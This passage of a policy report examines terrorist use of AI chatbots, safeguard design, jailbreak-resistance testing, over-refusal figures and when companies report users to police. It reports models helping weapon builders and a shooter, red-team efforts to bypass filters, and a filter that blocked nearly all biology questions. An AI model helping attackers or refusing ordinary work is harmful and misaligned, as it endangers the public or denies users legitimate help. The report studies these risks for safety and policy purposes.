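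There is less evidence about other groups. DW reports that researchers believe an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify drones, and that an Islamic State outlet published guidance on using AI in 2025. Moonshot analysts Yuri Neves and Emily Klein saw supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups trading prompts and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. That explosion killed more than a dozen people, so the case deserves at least as much scrutiny as the Las Vegas one. However, the finding that the cell researched bomb-making does not prove that the research made the attack possible.

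### Missile builders in Yemen

The company that runs a chatbot has the conversations that interviewees can only describe from memory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases included conventional weapons for the first time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, there were six such cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

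The Yemeni users were running three programmes, for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reported that they had Claude write flight software that would otherwise have taken a team of engineers. They test-fired a rocket and it failed, which Anthropic knows because they asked Claude why, according to El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and it blocked their accounts.

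Anthropic didn't say who they were. The Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement, control northern Yemen, so they are the obvious suspects. A member of their political bureau said it would be "unreasonable and illogical" for them to rely on open sources to develop weapons. His denial is weak evidence, since he would be unlikely to confirm the story even if it were true. Still, the link to the Houthis is inferred from geography, so it is likely but not established.

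This is the best direct evidence of misuse in any of the cases here, because it comes from the users' own requests rather than anyone's memory. But outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic could see what the users typed but not what they built. Anthropic knew of the failed test only because the users mentioned it.

The case also shows that uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. By that definition, the uplift in Yemen was zero because the rocket didn't work. Yet a small group without enough engineers got as far as a test launch, and Claude seems to have done a good part of the software work first. Refusals evidently didn't stop them, and account monitoring stopped them only after they had fired a rocket. The failure is mildly reassuring because it suggests that software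 help has limits for a group that has to build real hardware, but a later test might have worked.

The users did all this with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It also says that it published the most notable cases, not typical ones, so they can't show how often people try to build weapons with Claude. A missile programme in rebel-governed territory also has little in common with the situation CIS tested, in which one person uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a local target.

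### More than 30 cases and more than 70 deaths

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a public tally of such cases. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, and Novinky.cz gave the same totals in November. The tally includes only real plots or attacks in which AI served as an "operational assistant", so propaganda on its own doesn't count. However, a case counts the same whether AI helped design a bomb or only answered a question about opening hours.

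The death toll is even easier to misread, because it counts everyone killed in an attack, however little the chatbot contributed. The average is a little over two deaths per case, but some attacks kill nobody and a few kill many. New Delhi and Tumbler Ridge would together make up more than a quarter of 70 deaths, if the tally includes both. Novinky.cz's headline translates as "AI helped plan attacks. More than 70 deaths confirmed," but even if the deaths are confirmed, AI's part in causing them is not.

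*"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, gives a narrower count of at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It analyses twelve violent plots in detail. Its count doesn't contradict Tech Against Terrorism's figure, because ICCT covered only those two regions. The paper opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August, who police said "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack". Police presented both the AI use and the attack plan as unconfirmed, but a count can only include the case or leave it out.

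Whether a case counts as planning is a matter of judgement. DW reported that the man suspected of starting the Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire started by a dropped cigarette. A prosecutor might use the images as evidence of his state of mind, but nobody needs such images or legal information to light a fire.

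Both counts almost certainly miss cases. Investigators usually learn what a person asked a chatbot only after an arrest or an attack, when they can search his devices or demand records from the company. They may not think to look, and DW notes that security agencies often don't release what they find. Plotters whom nobody detects aren't counted, and no company has records of what someone asked an open-weight model running on his own computer. Court cases also take months or years, so a count made today partly reflects how people used the chatbots of 2024 and 2025.

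A rising count can also exaggerate the danger. In an analysis that Small Wars Journal republished, two researchers found that documented plots involving AI increased significantly during 2025. Some increase was bound to happen because people were using AI more in general. Suppose police in a region uncover 100 plots a year, and chatbots don't affect how many people plot or how well they do it. If 10% of plotters use a chatbot in the first year and 50% a few years later, the true number of AI-linked plots rises from 10 to 50. If investigators also get better at finding the conversations, and detect 30% of them at first and 80% later, the recorded number rises from 3 to 40. The record is too low in both years, and it shows a thirteenfold increase even though chatbots have added no danger in this example.

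A count of plots that involved chatbots can't show whether chatbots caused any of them. It can support CIS's forecast that use will increase, but judging whether AI adds to violence requires other evidence, such as the total number of attacks, the share that succeed, and whether plotters who used a chatbot attempted harder things than similar plotters who didn't. Even that last comparison can mislead, because people with more ambitious plans have more to ask a chatbot about.

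Emily Klein of Moonshot told DW that there "isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causally creating more terrorists", though she thinks chatbots can speed up someone's path to violence by validating grievances. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, has seen lone attackers turn to chatbots for the support they once sought online from militants in conflict zones. He expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but doesn't think AI alone will make them succeed or that it will cause many more attacks overall.

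## Can safeguards improve without blocking legitimate users?

Safeguards against some kinds of harm have already improved without blocking more legitimate users. Anthropic has measured filters that became harder to bypass, cheaper to run and less likely to refuse ordinary users. But its figures cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for conventional attack planning, which the Center for Internet Security (CIS) tested.

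CIS rated it unlikely that platforms would become significantly safer while staying fully useful. This forecast assumes a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. That tradeoff exists when a company makes an existing safeguard stricter, but a company can also build a better one.

### Why the problem is hard

An attacker might ask the same question as a legitimate user, in the same words, and invent an innocent reason for asking. A chemist might ask which substances are dangerous together because she has to store them, a security manager might ask where a building is weakest so he can fix it, and a novelist might want a plot that experts would find believable.

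Safeguards can also hinder medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about extracting toxins would have blocked that research.

Filters usually deal with this uncertainty by scoring each request by how harmful it looks. The company picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. As an example with invented figures, suppose a platform receives a million legitimate questions on sensitive subjects and 100 malicious ones.

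| | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 80 of 100 | 5,000 |
| Same filter, stricter threshold | 95 of 100 | 30,000 |
| Better filter | 95 of 100 | 5,000 |

The stricter threshold catches 15 more malicious requests but blocks 25,000 more legitimate questions, or about 1,700 for each extra catch. CIS's claim holds for this change, because the platform becomes safer but less useful. It doesn't hold for the better filter, which catches the same 15 without blocking any more legitimate questions. The platform still wrongly blocks 5,000 questions with that filter, so it isn't "fully" useful, but it wasn't before the change either.

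A company can also use a better filter to keep catching 80 malicious requests while blocking far fewer legitimate ones. Its choice depends partly on what its customers complain about. GAO observed in its 2025 *Spotlight* that developers' incentives mainly favour performance over security. So even if better filters are possible, companies may not use them mainly to stop attackers.

Suppose a very good filter misses only five malicious requests, and those five match, word for word, questions that 20,000 legitimate users also ask. A filter that reads only those words must give all 20,005 requests the same score, so the company can block all of them or none. To separate them, the company needs more information, such as the rest of the conversation or proof of who is asking. Otherwise, it needs an answer that is safe to give to everyone.

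### Anthropic's filters

In January 2025 Anthropic described filters that it trains from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had an AI model write large numbers of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, then trained the filters on them. One filter checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Sharma and colleagues considered it essential to include permitted subjects in the constitution to limit over-refusal.

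Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

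The version that withstood 405 people was therefore different from the one ordinary users could tolerate. This makes the 2025 work alone weaker evidence against CIS's forecast than it appears from its headline figures.

The follow-up a year later is stronger. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack a 2025-type filter set to refuse little, and they found 13 serious holes, four of which worked on every test question. The researchers then redesigned the filter to read the answer together with the question, since an answer can look innocent by itself. To save money, they added a cheap first check for all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second one. In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a small calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost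 no computing cost.

The table shows the results for the four systems. A serious hole means that an attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Serious holes per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
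| Two-stage check | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Between the first row and the last, the rate of serious holes fell by 73%, refusals fell by about a third, and the cost fell by more than 96%. This result matches the better filter in the invented example, and CIS's claim doesn't hold for it. The lower cost also matters because a company is more likely to screen everyone, including people on free accounts, if screening is nearly free.

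The final figure for holes is uncertain, though, because it rests on a single hole in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 in that many attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence. Testers found eight holes in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the older type, which had 13 in 695,000. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, which may explain some of its improvement.

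An average refusal rate across all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If only 10,000 of those requests concerned chemistry or biology, and all the refusals fell on them, a scientist would have one in 20 questions refused. Something like this may well happen, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate filters did.

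All of these filters can be beaten. Experts outside the reward programme found ways past the two-stage version that worked across the test questions, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems.

Both sets of filters cover only CBRN weapons, so they cover none of CIS's four topics, since a conventional bomb is not a CBRN weapon. Anthropic could write a constitution covering attacks on power stations or police officers and train a filter from it in the same way. That filter would probably work less well, because questions about planning look so ordinary. This may also be why the models Tech Against Terrorism tested refused planning questions much less often than questions about explosives.

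### A strict filter that became a better one

Anthropic made both kinds of change to one product in 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. It expected many false alarms but accepted them to release the model weeks or months sooner. Blocked users lost less than they would have with a flat refusal, because they got an answer from Opus 5, a model less capable in biology.

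Over the next several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to spell out harmless uses, took advice from experts and retrained the filter. In August it reported that blocks on biology requests had fallen by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and students asking about cells benefited most. Anthropic kept blocking professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design and, as a safety margin, borderline requests that were very likely harmless.

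The 85% reduction is impressive partly because the original filter blocked nearly a whole science. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a second reduction in September, of about 60% in cybersecurity interventions per session, but some of that came from the company's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. Allowing more uses makes the product more useful, but it isn't evidence that the filter has become better at distinguishing legitimate users from others.

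Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November, by about 55% overall and 40% in biology. If the two biology reductions compound, the filter now blocks about 9% of what it blocked at launch. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones but gives no figures to support this, so outsiders can check only the reduction in blocks.

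Security fixes can also increase false alarms. In July, Anthropic added a filter that blocked one particular jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The US government had imposed export controls because of that jailbreak. The figure covers only a known technique, which is much easier to block than new ones. A month earlier, a company spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as Anthropic adjusted its filters to new threats. The spokesperson was discussing limits on using the model for AI development, but a company in a hurry probably widens any filter first and makes it more precise later. CIS's forecast may therefore describe the first month after a new threat better than the first year.

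### Answering part of the question

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to avoid a strict choice between answering and refusing when it trained GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's request. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead assessed the model's answers and rewarded it for being as helpful as it could within the rules.

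During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. In an invented example, a user asks about a dangerous process. Full instructions might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to professional standards might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. The test in the rules is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. If the user openly says he wants to hurt someone, the model should still refuse.

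When 20,005 people type the same words and five of them are dangerous, the company no longer has to guess which five if it can find an answer that helps the others a good deal and those five very little. This is a real advance, although a general explanation that may be enough for a student won't be enough for an engineer who needs the exact figure.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3, and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is fairer because GPT-5 was better than o3 in many other ways. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they also had people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

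| Human ratings | Trained to refuse | Trained to give safe partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched models: rated more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: rated more helpful | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness rose a lot and safety did not fall, which again counts against CIS's forecast. Clearly unsafe answers became a third less common in the matched comparison and half as common in GPT-5. The one setback was in the automated grading of openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, where the matched model with the new training did slightly worse than the one trained to refuse. The researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

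This evidence is more relevant to conventional attacks than Anthropic's, because more than half of the 9,000 prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, a category that includes planning an attack. But the researchers give no separate figure for attack planning, and petty crime could account for most of the result. They also used prompts from everyday traffic, so the test doesn't measure resistance to people who keep trying. GAO's investigators got a feasible plan out of ChatGPT the following spring. Because the training scores one answer at a time, it may do little to stop a user from assembling a plan over a conversation in which each answer is acceptable on its own.

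Other researchers want to keep refusals and make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. That should annoy fewer legitimate users, though it gives the engineer no more of what she asked for.

### Minutes, then hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own experts try to defeat companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that, over several generations of models, the time needed to find a jailbreak that works on most forbidden questions rose from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

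These figures are valuable because the institute doesn't sell AI models. But it didn't report whether the safer model also refused more legitimate users, so the fortyfold increase could in principle have come from strictness alone. Anthropic's measurements make that less likely, at least for filters like its own.

The 40-fold figure also applies only to "certain malicious request categories". According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, companies have hardened their models against a subset of misuse, and the speaker's team can still bypass the safeguards on other requests in about ten minutes. The subset probably consists mainly of biological and chemical weapons, which companies have said they consider the greatest danger. If so, safeguards against conventional attack planning can still be bypassed that quickly, which would explain why CIS succeeded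 on every topic in late 2025 while the institute was reporting rapid progress.

The time needed to beat the safeguards also varies widely between companies, from 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models, according to the same speaker. A company with weaker safeguards could therefore make them several times harder to beat by copying a company with stronger ones, without any new research.

### Checking who is asking

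Vetting users gives a company information that the wording of their questions leaves out. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When it blocks a request in either field, a less capable model answers instead. Organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

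Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 wrongly blocked questions in the invented example came from people who could prove their profession. If the company let those people through, wrongly blocked questions would fall to 2,000 and the filter would still catch 95 malicious requests. The company could then set a somewhat stricter threshold for everyone else and still wrongly block fewer than 5,000 questions.

The other 2,000 are harder to help. Novelists, curious teenagers and retired engineers have no licence to show. Vetting is also slow. In September the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations. And someone with legitimate credentials may still intend harm. The man who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas was a serving special forces soldier, and a programme that gave soldiers fuller answers about explosives might well have accepted him.

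Anthropic's two programmes don't cover conventional attack planning. A similar scheme could work for some of the specialist topics involved, because bomb technicians and grid engineers are few and have employers who can vouch for them. It would be nearly useless for questions about crowds, routes and opening times. Too many people ask those for ordinary reasons, such as organising a wedding, for any platform to demand credentials.

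### What open-weight models limit

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Better filters and vetted access therefore protect only the platforms that a company runs itself. Even there, they deny a determined attacker only the help he couldn't get from a modified open-weight model.

That help may be considerable for biological weapons, where Anthropic says Fable 5 could provide capabilities that a malicious actor could not find elsewhere. The advantage may not last, because other developers can extract an advanced model's abilities by questioning it on a huge scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic warns that they can then release models with those abilities but without adequate safeguards. For much of the work of planning conventional attacks, the advantage may already be small, because the task requires organisation and patience more than rare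 expertise.

A stricter threshold does less good if blocked users can switch to an open-weight model. In the example, the stricter threshold caught 15 more malicious requests and blocked 25,000 more legitimate questions. If ten of those 15 users switched, the company would have stopped only five, and blocked 5,000 legitimate questions for each. Those five would mostly be impulsive people or people without the skill to run a model themselves. Stopping them still has some value, and they may be the most likely to give up. But the case for a stricter threshold weakens as open-weight models improve, while a better filter blocks no additional legitimate questions, however many attackers go elsewhere.

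## When do AI companies report users to the police?

Someone who has decided to hurt people can carry on after filters or refusals stop a chatbot from answering, so reporting them to the police is the main way a company can intervene. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to do this when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans for violence fall short of that threshold, and the company does not tell the police about them. OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shootings without notifying the police.

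### How a flag becomes a report

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of trouble. When it flags an exchange, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the rest of the conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can flag an alarming phrase regardless of what the user meant by it. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on because the user might carry out an attack.

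A user who seriously breaks the rules loses their account. OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts, and it tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal. Enforcement can come late: in GAO's covert test, one company suspended the account only after testing had ended.

A few cases go to a longer investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria and consult specialists in mental health and behaviour. If they conclude that the danger is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police.

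A reviewer can usually tell from the conversation whether a user broke the rules. To judge whether that user will attack anyone, the reviewer has to make a prediction, and the conversation may hold little evidence either way. So a company can be sure enough to ban a user but not sure enough to report them.

Other companies' published policies are worded more loosely. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when it considered this necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Google's rules on government requests allowed it to give an agency information if it reasonably believed this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Neither policy mentioned imminence, but both covered only what the company may disclose, so users and the police can learn little from them about what it discloses in practice.

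The US Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about users' messages, but makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency allows no delay. This exception may be one reason OpenAI's threshold includes the word "imminent".

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to the future attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account, but it saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not report it to the police.

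Some OpenAI staff seem to have disagreed with the decision not to contact the police. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the company made no report "despite recommendations from its safety team". This is compatible with O'Leary's account, since a company can overrule some of its staff and still call the outcome its judgement. If Windeler and Rice are right, people who had read the conversations wanted to act on them before they knew what would happen.

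After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

The June decision may have been correct under the ordinary meaning of "imminent", since the attack was eight months away and she may not have been planning it yet. But if so, the rule was poor, because planning takes time and the police have the best chance of stopping an attack early on. A company that waits until an attack is imminent can be surer of the threat, but it gives up much of that chance.

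OpenAI has since kept the phrase but changed how it applies it. The criteria now allow for a user who never mentions a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria, so that work probably began before the shootings. If the new criteria were in use by then, OpenAI might have identified this account by applying them to accounts it had already banned, but the letter doesn't mention any such check.

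OpenAI's letter was a response to political pressure. Solomon had summoned the company's executives to Ottawa two days earlier. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that he was disappointed by the lack of "substantial new safety protocols" and that the justice minister threatened regulation. In the letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated flags are. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

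### The lawsuits

Victims, relatives and witnesses are suing OpenAI and Altman in California, where the company is based, alleging that it was negligent. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in total after the new plaintiffs joined in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new lawsuits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since sued too.

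In a negligence case, plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused the harm. Causation will be hard to prove, because nobody knows what the police would have done with a worrying chat log in June 2025. OpenAI's statement that it would report the same account today makes the old decision look worse, but a company that tightens its rules after a disaster was not necessarily negligent before it.

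OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company also said that evidence would be easier to compel there.

Less than six weeks later, the province's privacy commissioner announced that OpenAI was challenging an order to produce documents for his own investigation of the shooting (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC, *Newsroom*). The company took the challenge to the provincial Supreme Court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Together, the two positions make it harder to believe that OpenAI's main concern is British Columbia's interest in the facts, though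 they don't strictly conflict, since the argument in California was about witnesses and records already in the province.

On 3 December the California judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. They are due to become public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited provincial privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. Her order doesn't decide whether the cases stay in California.

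The dates of the conversations may matter more than their most shocking passages. If the worst of them took place on the account that OpenAI banned, its reviewers could have read them in June 2025 and misjudged them. If they took place on her later account, perhaps nobody at the company read them until after the shootings, in which case the company failed to detect them in time. The Canadian Press also reports that some of the withheld conversations involved "tactical advice and operational guidance". This gives the plaintiffs grounds to complain about ChatGPT's answers as well as OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

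### A Canadian bill without a duty to report

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill covers chatbots as well as social media. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The law firm considers this almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The referral might help someone who is wavering, but users could ignore it, and those who never state an intention wouldn't receive it.

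The bill wouldn't require companies to tell the police. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that companies would have to describe any procedures they have for escalating serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so. *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, says a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

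The disclosures would be useful. But to judge OpenAI's decision fairly, an outsider would also need to know how many similar accounts it banned in the same period without telling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

The bill was still in committee on 5 December, with one day of public testimony left and amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide whether to add a duty to report. British Columbia has already complained that the bill falls short of what it wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

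In September, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, noted that Carney might have meant Bill C-34 or a separate bill. DLA Piper warns that even if C-34 passes quickly, some provisions may not take effect for years.

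### A thousand attackers among a billion users

Attackers are so rare that even accurate software would flag mostly innocent users, which would be a problem for any duty to report. Suppose a service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack, and its software catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be right.

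Reviewers then read every flagged conversation. Suppose they clear 99% of the flagged users who are innocent and report 90% of those who are attackers. The last row of the table shows what happens if the company tells reviewers to report more of the doubtful cases, so that they report 95% of the attackers but clear only 95% of the innocent users.

| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
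|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported, high threshold | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Reported, lower threshold | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |

Human review raises the share of correct alarms from under 1% to 45%. At 20 minutes per conversation, it would take about 34,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people, which a large company could easily afford.

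Human review works best when the context makes the user's intent clear. A reviewer who reads earlier messages may find that the user is writing a crime novel or was quoting a film. But reviewers don't read the conversations of the 100 attackers the software missed. Like filters, they can't tell a fantasist from an attacker who has typed the same things, because that depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. Reviewers also see 111 innocent people for every attacker, which could make dismissing flags a habit.

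Software flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, reviewers read it, and OpenAI considered it bad enough to close, so it was not lost among false alarms. The case falls between the bottom two rows of the table, where a company reports a user only if its threshold is low.

### Should companies report sooner?

In the example, the company reports 45 more attackers to the police under the lower threshold, along with 4,000 more innocent people, or about 89 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that, because a mistaken report usually leads to an unpleasant visit, while failing to report an attacker can lead to several deaths. The police can also check records that the company can't, such as gun licences and earlier complaints, so a weak signal may be more useful to them.

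*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a legal duty to report serious threats. It concedes that such a law may not fully resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm isn't necessarily clear. A law that adopted OpenAI's threshold, as the company understood it in June 2025, would not have required a report about Van Rootselaar. To change that outcome, legislators would have to require reports about less obviously dangerous people, most of whom would be innocent.

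Some of the visits would go badly. The article acknowledges that officers at the door can startle people and that the encounter can escalate into serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the conversations first. They would catch some mistakes, but they would be reading the same conversations as the reviewers, without the facts that only the police can find.

Privacy is a wider objection, because it concerns everyone whose conversations a company reads, including people it never reports. People tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might describe them to a chatbot and be directed to help, but he has a reason to keep quiet if he expects to be reported to the police. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece from the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy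 group, argues that unclear duties and heavy fines would push companies to monitor and report more than they need to. The argument has some force even though the bill contains no duty to report, because a company that can be fined for doing too little, but risks nothing by reporting an innocent person, will err towards reporting.

Users could also move to services that nobody monitors or run open-weight models on their own computers. In the example, the service reports 81% of attackers under the high threshold and 85.5% under the lower one. If just 53 of the 1,000 attackers left because of the lower threshold, the service would report no more attackers than before, but it would still send the police the names of 4,000 more innocent people.

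Careful planners seem the most likely to leave, and they may be the most dangerous. But many attackers are not careful. After losing one account for breaking the rules on violence, Van Rootselaar opened another with the same company.

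## What can police, site operators and lawmakers do?

Most of what the Center for Internet Security (CIS) recommends to police and site operators would make sense even if chatbots did not exist. CIS wants them to "evolve threat assessments, monitoring, and investigative techniques", and the concrete steps in its other publications are mainly long-standing security practice. Measures that deal with purchases, suspicious behaviour and the site itself have an advantage over chatbot safeguards because they work whichever AI system an attacker used. US lawmakers have mostly studied the problem, and their main bill on it has not become law.

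### Finding weaknesses and fixing them

A threat assessment estimates who might attack a place, how they might do it and what would stop them. It can rate a site as safer if only an engineer could find its weak points. After the tests by CIS and GAO, operators shouldn't rely on the difficulty of research for protection. They also shouldn't prepare mainly for elaborate plots, since most of the individual attackers known to have used chatbots chose simple methods.

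CIS gives event organisers more specific advice in *5 Steps to Help Secure Your City before a Large-Scale Event*. It recommends assessing each venue separately, including its perimeter, crowd movement and computer systems such as ticketing, and planning for a loss of power or network connections. It also recommends rehearsing responses to shootings, vehicle attacks and bomb threats with the police and medical services. For much of this, CIS refers readers to guides from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA also helps to run exercises, ranging from two-hour discussions to multi-day drills, according to its *All Stakeholders*.

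CIS sells MS-ISAC membership and markets threat monitoring for events through its *Special Event Risk Analysis & Advisory Services*. Operators can start with the government's guides, then decide whether they need more.

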